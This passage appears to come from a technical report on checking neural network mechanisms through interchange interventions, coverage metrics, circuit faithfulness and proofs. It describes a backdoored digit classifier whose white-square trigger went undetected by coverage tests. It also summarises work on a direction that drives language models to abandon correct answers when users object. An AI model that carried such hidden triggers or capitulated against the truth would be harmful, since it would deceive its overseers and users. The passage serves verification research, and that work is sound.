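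Activation patching can reveal more about a part's role by restoring a value instead of removing it. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers on algebra problems whose symbols change meaning from one sequence to the next. Sometimes a model can simply copy the answer from an identical problem earlier in the sequence. To find the part that does this, the team took one attention head's output from a sequence that allowed copying and inserted it into a run on a sequence that didn't. They measured the head's indirect effect:

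IE = P(copied answer, with the inserted output) − P(copied answer, without it)

Across 200 sequences, one head had an average effect of 0.91 and no other head exceeded 0.08. More than 97% of the time, that head promoted whichever symbol it attended to, even when the symbol was the wrong answer. This behavior fits copying much better than it fits working out the answer.

### Swapping an intermediate sum

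Patching can test a whole mechanism if the developer first writes it as a small program. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call this program a causal model, and their method has three steps:

1. Write the intended mechanism as a causal model with named intermediate variables.
2. Align each variable with a part of the network, such as a group of units in one layer.
3. Run interchange interventions. Take the variable's value from one input, the source, and insert it while processing another, the base. Do this in both the causal model and the network, and check whether their outputs match.

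If the outputs match for every variable and every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts what the network does both on ordinary inputs and under these interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) later used the same framework to describe many other methods, including activation patching and circuit analysis.

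Suppose a network adds three digits, a + b + c, and the developer intended it to compute S = a + b first and then add c. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6. The source input is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15 and has S = 9. The causal model returns 9 + 3 = 12 when it takes S from the source and c from the base. The developer then runs the network on the source, copies the values from the place where S should be, and inserts them during a run on the base. If the network stores S there and uses it, it should also return 12.

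That result wouldn't settle the matter, because each number in this source is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in the base. A place that stored b + c or a + c would also give 12. A less regular source, such as (4, 7, 9), distinguishes them:

| What the place stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
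| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the answer depends on | 6 | 6 |

Even a swap from the second source can't show that the network has already added a and b. The network would also return 12 and 14 if it still stored the two numbers separately at that place, because the swap would replace both. The developer could check this by comparing the values there for 1 + 8 and 4 + 5, which should be the same if only the sum remains. The dispute over whether the Clock network has added its angles by the end of attention concerns the same issue.

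### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's:

IIA = swaps with matching outputs ÷ all swaps tested

Three digits have 1,000 possible combinations and therefore a million ordered pairs of base and source. Developers usually test a random sample.

A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and a lower IIA. In an example from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a network should return true only if its inputs x1 and x2 are both 1. It computes

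h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2

and returns true if h1 + h2 is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. In the intended mechanism, h1 carries x1 and h2 carries x2. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping h1 should therefore give true, because x1 is now 1 and x2 still is. But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5 to get 0.95, and returns false.

There are 16 ordered pairs for each of the two units, or 32 swaps. The network gets 26 right, so its IIA is 81.25%. That is only slightly better than the 75% a network would score by always returning false, since 24 of the 32 swaps should give false. Only eight swaps should change the base input's answer, and the network gets four of those right. A developer should report accuracy on such swaps separately. In the study of sentence pairs, Geiger and colleagues calculated their success rates only from swaps that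 changed the label.

### Training the mechanism in

Developers can also use these swaps as training examples. In interchange intervention training, the loss includes the difference between the network's output after a swap and the causal model's output. If that part of the loss reaches zero for every pair, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. In the two-unit example, a single training step raised the IIA to 100%. After that step, h1 still contains 0.05·x2, but this is too little to affect any answer.

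A larger test used pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should report. During training, certain digits never appeared in certain positions, while the test pictures included them there. Every version below had an ordinary accuracy of at least 99% on the training pictures:

| Training method | Accuracy on test pictures | IIA on training pictures | IIA on test pictures |
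|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with rearranged pictures added | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange, swaps within one position only | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Interchange, swaps between positions too | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

Enforcing the mechanism accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. Swaps between positions also give the network combinations that were missing from its training data, and rearranging the pictures does much the same without any internal intervention. The sentence-pair task is better evidence that interchange training changes the mechanism. On that task, adding rearranged sentences gave perfect ordinary accuracy but very low IIA, while interchange training brought both to about 100%.

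*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes, and notes that the results can depend on which units the developer assigns to which variable.

After interchange training, IIA is a training score, so it is no longer independent evidence about the mechanism. It can be badly misleading. In the third row of the table, it is 99.5% on the training pictures but 16.9% on the test pictures. Testing on new inputs exposes that failure but could miss another. A swap can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces, as Geiger and colleagues point out for the two-unit example. Training could therefore make a network follow the intended variable in those unusual states but compute its answers to ordinary inputs some other way. The developer needs a test that training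 didn't use, such as uncut photographs on which the intended mechanism and a shortcut would give different answers. They could also ablate the other possible routes, which should make little difference if the network relies on the intended one.

### When the alignment does the computing

The examples so far assign each variable to particular units. In larger networks, a variable often corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search to find such directions. The method rotates a layer's coordinates, swaps the values of some of the new coordinates between inputs, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the causal model's as often as possible.

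This search also trains the alignment to pass the test, though it leaves the network unchanged. If the alignment can be any reversible function, passing may be no evidence that the network uses the intended algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly mild assumptions, some alignment will match a network to any algorithm for the task it solves. The main assumptions are that a layer's values differ for every input and that some setting of the layer produces each possible answer. A complicated enough alignment can then identify the base and the source, work out what the algorithm would return, and choose values that produce that answer, so the alignment does the computation that the developer hoped to find in the network.

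Sutter and colleagues also did this in practice, on the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. With a flexible non-linear alignment, randomly initialized Pythia language models reached an IIA of 100%, even though they couldn't do the task. Linear alignments came close to 100% only for a fully trained model.

One reply is that the flexible alignments had partly memorised the data. The IIA was low on test sentences with names absent from the alignments' training data. A developer should therefore reserve some names, digits or clinics for the final test, because new pairings of familiar ones make the test too easy.

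Another reply is to allow only linear alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no causal variable in a pretrained large language model is known to have a non-linear representation, but adds that researchers have questioned the linearity assumption. For example, they have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. A search limited to linear alignments might miss such a representation in a language model.

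### Dormant pathways and parasite features

Even a plain rotation can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has two values, g and n. The value g is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and later layers ignore it. The value n controls the verb, which is plural if n is above 0 and singular otherwise. Every test sentence has a singular subject, and n is always −0.5.

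A developer now aligns "gender" with the diagonal direction halfway between g and n. A sentence's position along this diagonal depends on g + n, which is −1.5 for "the man" and 0.5 for "the woman". Swapping the woman's position into the man's sentence raises g + n by 2, which adds 1 to both g and n. The state moves from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap leaves the verb singular. Both swaps fit the rule that women take plural verbs, although the network follows no such rule. A swap between two sentences about women would change nothing, so the verb would stay singular, which does not fit the rule.

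Makelov and colleagues had already described this kind of illusion. The swap activates a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs, since n never varies among them. In a reply, Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine variable can also lie partly along a direction that later layers ignore. For example, if n rose and fell with g, the diagonal would be a reasonable place to find the variable, even though only half of each swap affected the output. According to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025), Wu and colleagues also argued that such an explanation still helps predict and control the network.

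Both sides have a point, because they want different things from an explanation. Someone who only wants to steer the model may not care whether a pathway is normally dormant. But a developer who claims that the model uses the variable should check whether the part that later layers read varies with the variable on ordinary inputs.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar cases, which they call parasite features, in trained language models. One was in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that could add two-digit numbers. The proposed mechanism has a variable for whether to carry the one, which is true for 27 + 64 and false for 18 + 11. Swapping the false value into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The team used an alignment only slightly more flexible than a rotation and found a two-dimensional part of one layer where such swaps usually worked.

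With the identified part ablated, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% after ablating random parts of the same size. Other components may have compensated, but the result is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on the identified part. Intervening on the same carry signal also changed answers by amounts other than 10, which a real carry variable shouldn't do.

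One recommended check is to look at where ordinary inputs lie in the aligned space. For a genuine variable, such as the one that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects, the inputs already lie in the regions that produce their outputs. For the parasite features, all the inputs lay in a neutral region, and swaps had an effect only when they moved the inputs out of it.

### Several explanations that all pass

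Several incompatible causal models may also pass the test on the same network. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR (exactly one of two inputs is true). They tested two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logical steps and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment.

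These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is for a developer. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different place as a separate explanation, so there are fewer distinct algorithms than the 159 alignments suggest. The networks were also tiny, and training them to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations. But two different algorithms passed perfectly in the same network, and the team argues that anyone who expects larger networks to avoid the problem has to show why.

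*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents each variable. A developer has an advantage over a researcher studying an unfamiliar network, because the design may specify where the variable should be. Choosing that place beforehand rules out most of the alternatives. The developer should then test rival causal models at the same place, because a score of 98% is little evidence for the intended model if a rival also gets 98%.

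### Error margins and negative controls

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is usually estimated from a sample, which may be too small or may change while the developer is testing. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes stating the distributions of inputs and interventions before testing starts. A test that swaps each internal variable with probability 0.1 checks a weaker claim than one that uses probability 0.5, so their scores aren't comparable.

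To estimate IIA to within ε with probability 1 − δ, a sufficient number of randomly chosen swaps is

n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, this formula gives about 4,600 swaps. It is valid only if the developer chooses n beforehand. Someone who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin, and Asiaee gives one that stays valid however often they check. The simplest version of that margin is 4.8 points after 4,600 swaps. A version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

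The method also lets developers look for failures without distorting the score. If they test pictures with rulers five times as often as the stated distribution requires, each of those results counts for a fifth as much. These guarantees apply to the score, not to its interpretation, so a parasite feature could still pass with a very narrow margin of error.

Negative controls address a different worry, that the intervention might disturb the model whatever it targets. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied why language models abandon correct answers when a user objects. In each of eight models, they looked for a direction that separated cases where the model gave in from cases where it didn't. Before collecting data, they required a direction to score at least 0.70 at separating new cases, where 0.5 is guessing, and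 to do clearly better than directions fitted to shuffled labels.

They then ablated directions in three models, including one that had failed:

| Model | Validation score | Change in how often it gave in (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, failed | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, barely passed | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, passed | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

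The failed direction had outperformed the shuffled labels, so it would have counted as a discovery in a study that required only statistical significance. Ablating it had no clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's validation score predicts whether the model uses it.

Three models are too few to establish that. The intervals for the two Qwen models overlap heavily, so the data don't show that one ablation worked better than the other. The failed direction was also in a different model from the successful one, so a stronger control would have ablated a rejected or random direction in Qwen2.5-7B itself, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did with random parts of Llama. But whatever the explanation, the Llama-3.1-8B result shows that a direction can pass validation and still have no detectable effect on behaviour.

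### Fixing the test in advance

A developer who sees a disappointing score can usually improve it by allowing a more flexible alignment, dropping difficult inputs or lowering the pass mark. The trace record should therefore fix all three before the test. Suppose the skin-lesion developer wants to check that the border score depends on the lesion's outline, and expects one layer of the feature scorer to represent how irregular that outline is. The entries might be:

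| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alignment family | One coordinate of the chosen layer, after a rotation. No non-linear alignments. |
| Input distribution | Pairs of photographs from clinics that supplied none of the pictures used to find the rotation. Irregular outlines and rulers occur independently of each other. Half the swaps should change the border score. |
| Pass threshold | At least 95% of the swaps that should change the score do so by the predicted amount, within a stated tolerance. When the source differs from the base only by a ruler, at most 1% of swaps change the score by more than that tolerance. Both limits must hold after allowing for the margin of error. |
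| Negative control | Ablating the coordinate makes the border score less accurate than ablating any of 20 random coordinates in the same layer. |

Rulers have a separate limit because a combined score could hide a failure. If only one swap in fifty tested the effect of a ruler, a model could fail all of those swaps and still score 98% overall. These swaps also test only one coordinate, and a ruler could affect the border score through the rest of the layer, so the developer still has to edit rulers into whole photographs.

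If the model fails, the developer can look for the variable in another layer or try a different kind of alignment. They should then test the new alignment on photographs they haven't used before, and count every attempt. With twenty attempts and a 5% chance of a false pass each time, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 64%.

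## What structural coverage can mean for a neural network

A developer who finds the intended variable inside a model, and shows that the answer depends on it, still doesn't know what else the model does. Aviation engineers have the same problem with hand-written programs, so they identify any code that their tests didn't run and explain why it is there. This method is called structural coverage analysis. Since 2017, researchers have tried to adapt it to neural networks, mostly by counting the neurons that tests activate.

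### Counting active neurons

A neuron is a single unit in one of a network's layers. It adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function such as ReLU, and the result is its activation. Pei and colleagues, who introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with a testing tool called DeepXplore, counted a neuron as covered if at least one test pushes its activation above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = neurons with an activation above t on at least one test ÷ all neurons

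Suppose a layer has four neurons and t is 0. One test produces the activations 0.9, 0, 0.2 and 0, and another produces 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.7. Together they cover every neuron except the second, so coverage is 75%.

Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare this to statement coverage, the weakest measure in aviation. They also describe several finer versions:

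| Measure | What the tests have to do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Reach each of k equal parts of the range that a neuron's activation covered in training |
| Boundary coverage | Push each neuron above its training maximum and below its training minimum |
| Strong activation coverage | Push each neuron above its training maximum |
| Top-k coverage | Make each neuron one of the k most active in its layer |

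The basic measure is often very easy to satisfy. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, credit Sun and colleagues with showing that 25 random inputs cover close to 100% of neurons. Sekhon and Fleming used two inputs to cover every neuron of LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

The figure of 25 isn't a general rule. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) mentions only a "few input vectors". In Sekhon and Fleming's three networks, ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of neurons. In Usman and colleagues' tests, 7,386 runway images covered only 68% of the neurons in a small network that tracks the centre line. The standard test images for their most complex network covered all of its neurons, but the network misclassified 31% of those images.

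Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage in language models using 5,000 texts that each model classified correctly. At a threshold of 0.25, the texts covered all of BERT's neurons and 97% of Llama-2's. At 0.75, they covered 83% of BERT's and 37% of Llama-2's. A requirement doesn't determine which threshold is right.

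### A neural version of MC/DC

Sun and colleagues wanted a stricter measure, modelled on the aviation criterion MC/DC, in which each condition has to change a decision by itself. Their sign-sign criterion looks at pairs made up of a neuron and a target neuron in the next layer. Two inputs cover a pair if:

- the first neuron changes sign between the two inputs
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign
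- the target neuron changes sign.

The sign is that of the weighted sum before ReLU, and zero counts as positive. In their worked example, a layer with three neurons feeds the target:

| Input | Sums in the layer | Sum in the target neuron |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, 0, −0.1 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −1, 2, −1 | −14 |

The first neuron is the only one in its layer to change sign, and the target changes sign too, so these inputs cover the pair. But the second neuron causes the target's change. The target is 2 times the first activation, minus 7 times the second, plus the third. The second activation rises from 0 to 2, which contributes −14. Switching off the first neuron alone would only lower the target from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive.

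The criterion doesn't isolate one neuron's effect the way MC/DC isolates a condition's, because a neuron can change a great deal while keeping its sign, whereas a logical condition that stays true hasn't changed at all. Sun and colleagues added three versions that account for the size of changes, but none of them requires the other neurons to keep their values.

The criterion can still help testers find mistakes. Sun and colleagues searched for inputs to cover each pair in ten small digit classifiers and covered 87% to 100% of the pairs. Of these tests, 6% to 19% were adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that the network's answer should stay the same, but it changes. Ordinary test sets cover much less. Usman and colleagues measured 6% to 44% coverage on five networks, using a version of the criterion that groups neurons together.

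### Coverage and mistakes

Adding inputs of any kind to a test set usually raises coverage. Early studies often added adversarial examples, saw coverage rise, and concluded that coverage was sensitive to errors. Chen, Yan and colleagues repeated this with a control in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020). A set of 5,000 ordinary images gave an image classifier a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

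They then kept test set size fixed across nine combinations of model and data. Structural coverage generally had at best a weak positive correlation with the share of inputs that revealed errors. Measures of how much a test input's activations differ from those seen in training did better, but only on about half of the combinations.

Ren and colleagues asked the same question about language models. They altered sentences so that some changes made the model give a wrong answer, while others of a similar kind, such as a misspelt word, left its answer the same. Both sets of changes raised coverage by nearly the same amount. For models that only generate text, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and 22.1 with the harmful ones.

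The paper gives the average extra coverage from errors as 0.32% in its abstract and 0.28% in its results text, while the values in its results table average about 0.23 percentage points. The discrepancy hardly matters, because on any of these figures almost all the gain came from adding new sentences rather than errors.

Coverage was somewhat more useful for guiding a search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts at random, and 1,589 of them fooled the model. When they instead kept altering the texts that raised any of three coverage measures, 2,045 out of 10,000 fooled it. The abstract correctly reports this as an increase of 4.56 percentage points, but the introduction gives 3.35%, which nothing in the results supports. Using a single measure added between 0.15 and 2.26 points. Both methods used the same number of texts, but the guided search took longer, and the random search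 could have tried more texts in that extra time.

Coverage succeeded most clearly at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets made by slightly altering a much smaller sample. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 cases on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text generation. A developer could therefore use coverage to detect a repetitive test set.

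Usman and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to finding unintended functions. They put a white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images, so that a digit classifier learned to output "7" whenever the square was present. This is a backdoor, a hidden function that a particular trigger activates. The network classified 98.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 10.4% of those with the square.

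They then built test sets with the square in 0% to 10% of the images. Neuron coverage and all four neural versions of MC/DC were almost the same for every set, although some finer measures, including boundary coverage, rose. Ordinary images alone covered every neuron at a threshold of zero, so an engineer following aviation practice would have had no coverage gap to explain, even though the network had a backdoor.

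### Why an uncovered neuron explains so little

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) explain in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* why coverage works better for ordinary programs than for neural networks. Inputs that reach the same part of a program tend to pass or fail together, so a tester can learn a lot by trying a few inputs for each part. A neural network has no obvious parts with this property, because almost every input uses almost every neuron and the outcome depends on how strongly each neuron responds.

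When tests don't run some part of an ordinary program, an engineer can explain the gap by looking for the requirement behind that code. A gap in neuron coverage is harder to explain. Usman and colleagues found a neuron that no test had activated and concluded that either the network didn't need it or the tests were inadequate. Both are plausible, but nothing about the neuron shows which is right, because it can't be traced to a requirement.

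Full coverage is no more informative about the mechanism. The earlier networks that compute ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2) have one neuron each, and the single test (2, 2) gives both 100% coverage. A developer who wanted the first network could not tell from this figure which of the two they had.

One response is to look for larger parts of the network that have a meaning. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) estimate how much each neuron contributed to an answer by working backwards from the output. The most important neurons in each layer form a decision path, and they measure coverage by how many different kinds of path the tests exercise. Blanking out the neurons on a path changed the network's answer 98.9% of the time on average, so the paths contain neurons that matter. The measure also distinguished test sets of equal size that contained different numbers of natural errors.

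This is closer to what a developer needs, but the paths still come from the trained network. If a skin-lesion classifier uses rulers, some of its paths will run through neurons that respond to rulers, and a thorough test set will cover those paths too. Someone still has to compare the paths with the intended mechanism.

### Measuring what the traced mechanism leaves out

A closer counterpart to structural coverage is to measure how much of the model's behaviour the intended mechanism explains. Researchers call the parts of a network that carry out a task, and the connections between them, a circuit. If a developer traces the intended mechanism to a circuit, that circuit is like code that traces to a requirement. The developer should treat any behaviour the circuit doesn't account for as a possible unintended function until someone explains it.

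A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model on the task. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare scores. One common measure is

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) ÷ (F(M) − F(∅))

where F is the average score on the task, M is the whole model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the three scores are 4 for the model, 3.6 for the circuit and 0 for the ablated model, faithfulness is 90%.

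Averages can hide large differences between a model and a circuit. Suppose the model scores 2 on each of two inputs, while the circuit scores 4 on one and 0 on the other. Both average 2, so faithfulness is 100%, although the circuit's score is wrong on both inputs. A developer should therefore also compare the model and the circuit on each input, and report the largest differences as well as the average.

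The best-known example concerns sentences like the one about John and Mary. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues described a circuit made up of 26 of the 144 attention heads in a small version of GPT-2. By itself, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, leaving 13% unexplained.

When the team simultaneously ablated all the main heads that copy the right name into the answer, the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5%, because backup heads took over.

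Faithfulness alone can't reveal a backup. Suppose a main component gives the right answer a score of 10, and a backup gives it a score of 9, but only if the main component is missing. A circuit with only the main component scores 10, the same as the model, so it is perfectly faithful. But if the developer removes the main component from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 9, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

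This is the idea behind the team's test of completeness. For a set K of components in the circuit, they removed K from both the circuit and the model and measured

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In a complete circuit, this should be small for every possible K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so researchers can check only some of them.

A backup resembles deactivated code, which engineers keep for certain configurations and have to show can't run by accident. Users don't ablate components, but an unusual input might leave the main component inactive, and further training might weaken it. If the backup uses a shortcut, the model could then change from the intended mechanism to the shortcut with little effect on its test score. The usual explanations for gaps in code have rough counterparts in a model:

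| Gap in code | Counterpart in a model | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | A component works only on kinds of input that the tests omitted | Add such inputs and trace the mechanism again |
| Missing requirement | A component helps with the task, but the description of the mechanism omits it | Decide whether its contribution is acceptable, then describe and test it |
| Dead code | A component never affects the output | Remove it and repeat the tests |
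| Deactivated code | A component acts only when another is inactive | Find out when that can happen, and test the component by itself |

Engineers can usually decide which explanation applies by reading the code. In a model, some of the remainder may fit none of the rows because nobody can tell what it does.

### Error terms in circuit tracing

Some methods show the remainder explicitly. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, which replaces some of a language model's layers with a more readable substitute. The substitute consists of features, units that are active only rarely and often have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular city. It isn't a perfect copy, so for each prompt the team calculates an error term:

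error = output of the original layer − output of the substitute

If the original layer outputs 5.0 and the features account for 4.2, the error is 0.8. Adding it back makes the substitute match the model exactly on that prompt. Any substitute would match after the same correction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the model. When the team tested the substitute without error terms on an 18-layer model, the largest version predicted the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

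Circuit tracing produces a diagram of how features influence each other and the answer. Error terms in the diagram can have arrows leading out but none leading in, because the method doesn't show what produced them. If much of an answer comes from error terms, a developer knows that the diagram is missing something important, but not what. The diagram also has gaps that the error terms don't cover. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, point out that circuit tracing doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

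### Models with fewer connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to shrink the remainder by training a different kind of model. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to many others. The team trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They hoped that a neuron with few connections would learn a single, simple job.

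The researchers tested the models on 20 small tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they replaced parts of the model with their average values over the training data and searched for the smallest circuit that could still reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. When the researchers instead ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance dropped severely, so the rest contained no backup that could fully take over.

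The search is a flawed measure of faithfulness because it rewards circuits for doing the task, not for matching the model. If another component causes the full model to make a mistake, the search rewards leaving that component out. Gao and colleagues write that their ablation method isn't a perfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter test.

The circuit for closing quotations is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer. Together, the two neurons and the two attention channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 can matter only for other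 text. The team checked the circuit's components on the wider training data, and some but not all kept exactly the same meaning.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. From this description, Gao and colleagues predicted two mistakes. Extra open brackets in a comment before a simple list should make the model close the list with two brackets. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model use only one. The full model made both mistakes, and ordinary models of similar ability also made the second.

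This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the explanation predicted behaviour that the original task didn't include. It also shows that a developer can find a dangerous behaviour inside the traced mechanism, not only in the remainder. But the bracket circuit is more complex than the description suggests. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out 59 components with another 1,217 connections.

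*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits for particular tasks. It notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining a weight's role in general would account for more of the model than explaining its role in one task. The study tested one of OpenAI's sparse models and a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, with Pythia-70m as an ordinary control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the study's tests, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models.

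Every zero weight has a trivial explanation, because it has no effect on the output. In a model with one non-zero weight in 1,000, someone could therefore claim to have explained 99.9% of the weights without understanding any of the non-zero ones. Developers should instead report the share of non-zero weights explained, preferably giving more importance to those that affect the output most.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect the approach to produce a leading model. They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with simple translators between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's "quotation type" value and applied the translated change to the ordinary model,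 it became much more likely to use the other quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't measure how much of the ordinary model the sparse one explains.

### A rare behaviour in a small remainder

Even a tiny remainder can contain the behaviour a developer most needs to find. Suppose a traced mechanism perfectly predicts a skin-lesion model's risk estimate except on one picture in 10,000, where a mark in the corner makes the model output a risk of 0 when the mechanism predicts 1. The average difference is only 0.0001. If the developer tests 1,000 random pictures, there is about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90) that none of them has the mark and the measured remainder is zero.

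Replacing components with their average values can make the problem worse. If a component outputs 10 on one picture in 10,000 and 0 on all the others, its average is 0.001. Replacing 0 with 0.001 has almost no effect on an ordinary picture, so a search for the smallest circuit will discard the component. The circuit will still look faithful because the test pictures don't activate the discarded component.

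A developer can improve the odds by searching the remainder for unusual inputs. One way is to look for inputs that make the model and the circuit disagree as much as possible, starting with the hazards in the trace record. Another is to find inputs that strongly activate components outside the circuit and check what those inputs have in common. Boundary coverage might help here, since it flags neurons that go beyond their usual range. Li and colleagues used a network's internal values to choose test inputs. They selected pictures whose values in the last hidden layer represented the whole collection well, and needed only about half as many labelled pictures to estimate accuracy with the same precision. But their method is designed to estimate an average, so it may miss a rare behaviour.

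### Proofs that bound the remainder

A finite search can't rule out rare behaviour on untested inputs, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved how accurate small transformers are at picking the largest of several numbers.

The simplest way to prove that a network correctly outputs the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 is to run it on every input. This takes about 16.8 million runs, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof can use an explanation of how the network works: attention finds the largest number, and the network copies it to the output. The proof uses the weights to calculate the smallest lead this mechanism could give the right answer over any wrong answer, for a whole group of inputs. It then subtracts the most that the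 rest of the network could reduce that lead. If any lead remains, the network is right on every input in the group, including those nobody has run.

The proof therefore needs only a limit on the remainder's effect, not an understanding of it. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to need a better understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Using an explanation in a proof also tests it without depending on a choice of test inputs, because a wrong account of the mechanism will usually produce a weak guarantee or none.

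Proof is difficult mainly because it has to allow for the worst case from each unexplained part. Suppose the mechanism gives the right answer a lead of 5, and three unexplained parts can each reduce that lead by at most 1. A lead of at least 2 remains, so the proof succeeds. With ten such parts, the lead could fall by 10 in the worst case, so the proof fails even if the parts mostly cancel out and the network is never wrong. Larger networks have many more parts and layers, and the allowances for error compound from one layer to the next.

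A guarantee about accuracy can also leave room for rare failures. A network proven right on at least 99% of 16.8 million inputs could still be wrong on as many as 168,000 of them. But if the proof works through groups of inputs, the developer can identify the groups it failed to cover and test or investigate them, much as an engineer can with code that the tests never ran.

For photographs, the developer would first have to define the inputs and the right answers precisely, which is hard for a diagnosis. A narrower requirement may be easier to state formally. For example, the developer could specify a set of ruler images and positions, and try to prove that adding any of these rulers in any of these positions to a given photograph changes the predicted risk by at most 0.02. The proof would cover only the photographs, rulers and positions specified, but it would hold whether the ruler's influence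 came through the border score, a backup or a component nobody had noticed.

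## Training choices meant to make language models safe

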